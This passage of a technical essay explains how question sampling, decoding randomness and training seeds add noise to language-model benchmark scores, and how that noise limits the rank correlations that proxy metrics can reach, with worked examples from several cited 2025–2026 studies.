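Swapping whole tasks instead would test a claim about new tasks, but six tasks allow only 64 swap patterns, so the p-value cannot fall below 1/64, or about 0.016.

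Deutsch and colleagues recommend a version that randomly decides, separately for each cell, whether to swap it. In their simulation, this version was the most likely to detect that ROUGE was better than a damaged copy of itself, while Williams' test, a common choice in machine translation, almost never did. But they measured only how often each test found a real difference, not how often it reported one that didn't exist. Swapping cells independently ignores what the cells in a row have in common, as the naive bootstrap does, so part of the test's apparent power may come from understating the noise. With 18 models and six tasks, swapping whole models is the safer choice.

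## Noise in the benchmark scores: training seeds, decoding seeds and small tests

Benchmark scores contain errors because they depend on which questions the test contains and which answers the model happened to give. If the claim is about a training recipe, the score also depends on which run of the recipe produced the model. Even a perfect proxy would disagree with a ranking that contains these errors, but the analysis so far has treated the ranking as true and counted every disagreement against the proxy.

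### Thirty questions

If a model answers half of AIME's 30 questions correctly, the standard error of its score is √(0.5 × 0.5/30), or 9.1 percentage points. At the same accuracy, the standard error is 5.2 points on HMMT's 93 questions and 1.3 points on the 1,379 questions from MMLU-Pro.

Patel and colleagues average each score over five runs with different decoding seeds, which removes only part of this error. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the variance in two. Let $A$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $x$ the question and $\epsilon$ the decoding seed:

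$$\operatorname{Var}_{x,\epsilon}[A] = \operatorname{Var}_x\big[\mathbb{E}_\epsilon[A]\big] + \mathbb{E}_x\big[\operatorname{Var}_\epsilon[A]\big].$$

The first term on the right is question noise. Some questions suit the model better than others, so a different set of 30 would give a different score. The second term is decoding noise, which comes from the model answering the same question differently on different tries. With $K$ answers to each question, the second term shrinks to $1/K$ of its size and the first stays the same.

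A model that always solves half the questions and never solves the rest has only question noise, while a model with a 50% chance on every question has only decoding noise. Real models fall in between. Wang finds that a Beta($p$, 1-$p$) distribution, where $p$ is the model's average accuracy, describes their chances on individual questions well. Under this distribution, each term equals $p(1-p)/2$. Five runs would cut the standard error on AIME from 9.1 points to 7.1, and unlimited runs would reduce it only to 6.5. For HMMT, the figures are 5.2, 4.0 and 3.7.

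Question noise matters to anyone who treats AIME as a sample of competition mathematics, as people usually do, but not to someone who cares only about these 30 problems.

### How much of the noise affects a ranking

All 18 models answer the same questions, so an unusually hard set lowers every score and may leave the ranking unchanged. The error that matters for a ranking is the error in the difference between two models:

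$$\operatorname{Var}[A-B] = \operatorname{Var}[A] + \operatorname{Var}[B] - 2\operatorname{Cov}[A,B].$$

Wang measured the standard error of the difference between two models' scores for more than 100,000 pairs of models on many benchmarks. It is usually close to the standard error of a single model's score, which is 9.1 points on AIME, because models with similar accuracy tend to solve the same questions. If two models' results on AIME were unrelated, the standard error of the difference would be 9.1 × √2, or 12.9 points.

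Most of the remaining noise comes from decoding, and a team can reduce it by averaging repeated runs. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the part of the standard error due to the choice of questions is typically less than half the part due to decoding. If it is exactly half on AIME, five runs lower the standard error of a difference to 5.5 points, and unlimited runs would lower it to 4.1. Repeated runs therefore improve a ranking more than a single score. Wang gives the example of HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions. Two models scoring near 50% must differ by 11 points to be significantly different if their results are treated as unrelated, but by only 2 to 4 points if they are compared question by question and many answers are averaged.

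The AIME figures are rough because the split between decoding noise and question noise depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. On CRUXEval, a coding test, decoding noise was larger at a temperature of 0.8, and question noise was larger at 0.2. Patel and colleagues mostly used 0.6.

A team can estimate its own decoding noise from five runs by computing the variance among the five answers to each question and averaging over questions. The standard deviation of the five total scores is a much poorer estimate. In Wang's simulation with 100 questions, averaging the per-question variances made the variance of the estimate about 500 times smaller.

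### The highest correlation a proxy can reach

The psychologist Charles Spearman, after whom ρ is named, worked out in 1904 how much measurement error lowers a correlation. Let the *reliability* $R$ of a set of scores be the share of their variance that reflects real differences between models. If the errors are independent of everything else,

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_{\text{proxy}}\,R_{\text{benchmark}}}.$$

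Even a perfect, noiseless proxy therefore can't be expected to exceed $\sqrt{R_{\text{benchmark}}}$. With a reliability of 0.8, the ceiling is 0.89. (The formula is for Pearson correlations, but it is a reasonable approximation for ranks.)

Reliability depends on how different the models are as well as on the test. Under the same assumptions as before, with five runs, each model's own error is about 3.9 points on AIME and 2.2 on HMMT. (This is the standard error of a difference divided by √2.) The ceilings are then:

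| Standard deviation of the models' true scores | Ceiling on AIME | Ceiling on HMMT |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 10 points | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| 5 points | 0.79 | 0.92 |

Noise in the AIME scores probably explains only a little of the gap between the linear ranker's ρ of 0.73 on AIME and 0.88 on MMLU-Pro. For noise alone to lower ρ from 0.88 to 0.73, the reliability of the AIME scores would have to be about 0.69, so the 18 models' true scores would have a standard deviation of only about 6 points. The models range from 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, so they almost certainly differ by more than that on competition mathematics.

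Noise matters much more when the models being compared are similar. Among models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, a low ρ on AIME could easily be due to noise in the AIME scores rather than a flaw in the proxy.

The formula may also overstate the damage from question noise, because the proxy values come from solutions to the same 30 problems. If those problems happen to suit one model, both its score and its proxy value may rise. Decoding noise affects only the score, since the proxy metrics don't require the model to generate anything.

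A team can estimate a benchmark's reliability by splitting its questions into two random halves and correlating the models' scores on them. If the correlation is $r$, the estimated reliability of the full test is $2r/(1+r)$. A correlation of 0.67, for example, gives a reliability of about 0.8.

### When the training run counts as noise

Variation between training seeds is a source of error in claims about a training corpus or recipe, because the same corpus or recipe would produce a different model with another seed. Someone choosing among 18 finished models doesn't need to correct for it, because if a lucky seed made Qwen3-8B better, the version people download really is better.

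Measuring the noise from training seeds directly requires training the same model repeatedly. For *Signal and Noise* (2025), Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues trained 20 models with 1 billion parameters, ten differing only in their starting weights and ten only in the order of the training data. The project took about 23,000 GPU hours, and few teams could repeat it with a larger model, so the researchers looked for a substitute that needed less compute. They tried the standard deviation of a benchmark score over the last checkpoints of a single run, divided by the average score. Across benchmarks, this measure explained 82% of the variance in noise from starting weights and 86% in noise from data order.

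The substitute therefore shows which benchmarks are noisy. But the two kinds of noise may differ in size, since they could correlate highly even if one were always twice the other.

Heineman and colleagues then divided the spread of scores among models by this noise to get a signal-to-noise ratio. The ratio explained 63% of the variation between benchmarks in how well small models predicted the ranking of DataDecide's 25 corpora at 1 billion parameters, while neither the spread nor the noise explained much on its own.

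The scoring rule can greatly change a benchmark's signal-to-noise ratio. On Minerva MATH, scoring final answers gave 1-billion-parameter models a ratio of 1.9, and rankings from 150-million-parameter models were right for 51% of pairs, about the same as coin flips. Scoring the probability a model gave to the correct solution raised the ratio to 88.6 and the decision accuracy to 90%. Averaging the last few checkpoints also helped, though less, raising decision accuracy on the average of 30 benchmarks from 68.9% to 71.3%.

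Adding questions reduced noise only up to a point. AutoBencher, a machine-written test with more than 30,000 questions, was noisier from checkpoint to checkpoint than a 300-question sample of ARC Easy. Extra questions average out changes that affect each answer independently, but not a change in the model that shifts many answers in the same direction.

In *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026) looked at single questions instead of whole scores, using 410-million-parameter models trained with several seeds. Questions from HellaSwag, PIQA and ARC-Challenge varied more between seeds than those from other tests. HellaSwag's total score is still fairly steady in the data of Heineman and colleagues, because the test has thousands of questions and many of the individual changes cancel out.

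### One training run for each corpus

Patel and colleagues ranked the 25 corpora using only the default one of DataDecide's three training seeds. Their decision accuracy of more than 0.85 therefore measures agreement with a ranking that might have been different with another seed.

The size of the difference could be checked with the existing models. If single-run scores are roughly normal and have a reliability of 0.8, even a perfect proxy would order only about 85% of pairs correctly. Averaging three runs per corpus would raise that maximum to about 91%. The actual reliability is probably higher than 0.8, since the best metric already orders more than 85% of pairs correctly, although selecting it from 80 candidates may have inflated that figure.

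Studies of pretraining data often have to interpret small differences. ReScraper is a 600-million-parameter model that extracts and cleans text from web pages. In *ReScraper*, Yu, Yan and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of three sizes on the model's output and on seven alternatives, including the raw text. They scored the pretrained models on 22 tasks, where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect accuracy. The last column of the table gives the largest standard deviation between training seeds at which the lead would still be significant with one run per method.

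| Model size | ReScraper | Best alternative | Lead | Largest tolerable seed noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 15.3 | 14.7 (FineWeb rules) | 0.7 | 0.25 |
| 1.4 billion | 27.3 | 26.2 (UltraX) | 1.2 | 0.43 |
| 2.8 billion | 31.8 | 30.7 (DataOrchestra) | 1.2 | 0.42 |

With five runs of each method, the tolerable noise would be roughly twice as large. ReScraper also came first at all three sizes, which is good evidence that its lead isn't just training luck. If all eight sources of text were equally good, this would happen about once in 512 tries. But all three comparisons use the same 22 tasks, which may happen to favour ReScraper.

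Some of the tasks also add a lot of noise for small models. At 400 million parameters, average scores on the three reading comprehension tasks range from -7 to 6, which is close to guessing. FineWeb's rules do best on these tasks, and DataOrchestra would rank second without them.

### A fine-tuning study that repeated its own run

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned models to reason in Greek and spent weeks interpreting small differences between training recipes. They built five more corpora to improve the scores before they tried retraining one configuration with nothing changed but the seed:

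| Seed | Average score | Logic score | Answers not in the requested format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% |

The 7.7-point range was larger than any effect of data or recipe they had measured. They calculate that they would need about 11 seeds per recipe to reliably detect their largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 to detect one of 3.2 points.

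They describe training variance as roughly twice the sampling error of ±3.4 points, but this seems to compare the full range across seeds, 7.7 points, with one side of a margin. If ±3.4 is a 95% margin, the standard error from sampling questions is about 1.7 points. The standard deviation between seeds is 4.4 points, about two and a half times as large, which makes the variance more than six times as large. Both ratios are imprecise, because three runs are compatible with a true standard deviation anywhere from about 2 to 28 points.

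Two runs have nearly the same scores, and the third went wrong, mostly in logic and in following the answer format. This pattern also doesn't look like ordinary scatter. Running a few more seeds would show how often such failures happen, which may be more useful than a standard deviation.

### An objection to using training seeds as the yardstick

Wang argues against using the spread between training seeds to judge whether a difference is real, because repeated runs on the same questions can't reveal question noise, and because some seeds produce models that are truly worse. Wang compared pairs of models that differed only in their training seed, and checked how often a significance test based on question and decoding noise found a difference. It found differences more often than chance would produce on a benchmark labelled "nq", and less often on HellaSwag.

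The objection is right for comparisons between finished models. The Greek model trained with seed 43 scored 7.5 points below the one trained with seed 42, and a user should prefer the higher-scoring model. But both models used the same recipe, so it would be wrong to conclude that the seed-43 model's recipe was worse, and a test based only on question and decoding noise wouldn't prevent that mistake. A claim about a recipe has to account for both training noise and question noise.

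### Sparse autoencoders

Seed noise can be larger than the differences a benchmark is supposed to detect. Sparse autoencoders help researchers interpret a language model by breaking its internal activity into simpler features. Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so researchers compare autoencoders using proxy metrics from the SAEBench suite.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained four variants of one design with three seeds each and scored every autoencoder at ten points in training. Only seven of the 34 metrics showed differences between variants that clearly exceeded the noise, and four of those seven just measure how accurately the autoencoder reconstructs its input. On nine metrics, the best variant was different for each seed.

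This is about what chance alone would produce. If four variants are equally good, three seeds will produce three different winners 37.5% of the time, or on about ten of the 27 remaining metrics. The result could mean that the metrics are poor or that the variants barely differ in quality. Either way, if a researcher trained each variant only once, the winner would depend on the seed.

Repeating the evaluation wouldn't reveal this problem. Chanin also scored the same autoencoder five times, and most metrics hardly changed. One of them, sparse probing with a single feature, had a standard deviation of only 1.2% of its average, yet it was among the nine metrics on which the winner was different for every training seed.

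Using more tasks may make a metric more reliable. The most reliable metric in the audit uses 113 datasets, while the standard version of the same test uses five. The 113-dataset version also fits its classifiers more carefully, which may be part of the reason.

### What to buy next

A team with more compute to spend can write the error in one score as a sum and see which part is largest. With $S$ training runs, $Q$ questions and $K$ answers per question from each run, the error variance is

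$$V = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{S} + \frac{\sigma_Q^2}{Q} + \frac{\sigma_D^2}{SQK},$$

where $\sigma_T^2$, $\sigma_Q^2$ and $\sigma_D^2$ are the variances from training, questions and decoding. For a ranking, $\sigma_Q^2$ should include only the part of question noise that differs between models. Doubling a quantity halves every term it appears under, so the best purchase is the one that removes the most variance for its cost.

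In the Greek study, one training run has a total standard error of about 4.7 points. Doubling the number of questions would lower it to 4.6, while adding a second training run would lower it to 3.6. For finished models, the training term disappears. Adding questions then always helps at least as much as adding the same number of extra answers, because more questions reduce both remaining terms.

*Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026) uses a similar formula for agents that learn to find objects in small mazes. Detecting a 10-point gap between two designs takes about ten pairs of training runs if the score is the agents' final success rate. It takes about a hundred pairs if the score is a yes-or-no verdict on whether each agent learned the task, because 76% of the variation in that verdict is evaluation noise.

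A more accurate score raises the ceiling on ρ, but it does little to reduce the uncertainty from having few models and tasks. With $M$ models and $T$ tasks, the variance of the average ρ is roughly

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar\rho) \approx \frac{(1-\rho^2)^2}{M-3}\left(q+\frac{1-q}{T}\right)+\frac{\omega^2}{T},$$

where $q$ is the correlation between the errors on two tasks and $\omega$ is the standard deviation of the proxy's true ρ from task to task. This treats the proxy as fixed. For the study of 18 models and six benchmarks, take ρ = 0.81 and $q$ = 0.5, and suppose the team can double its evaluation budget. Each option below then costs about the same to run if the new models and tasks resemble the old ones. The AIME column assumes that the models' true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points.

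| Purchase | Ceiling on AIME | Standard error of average ρ, if ω = 0.05 | Standard error of average ρ, if ω = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.93 | 0.071 | 0.091 |
| Ten answers per question instead of five | 0.95 | 0.071 | 0.091 |
| Twice as many questions | 0.96 | 0.071 | 0.091 |
| 36 models instead of 18 | 0.93 | 0.050 | 0.076 |
| 12 tasks instead of 6 | 0.93 | 0.067 | 0.078 |

Adding models helps most if the proxy works about equally well on every task. If it works much better on some tasks than on others, adding tasks helps nearly as much, as long as the new tasks don't closely resemble the old ones. To find out which case applies, the team could first add two or three tasks of a different kind, such as agent tasks, and see how much ρ changes.
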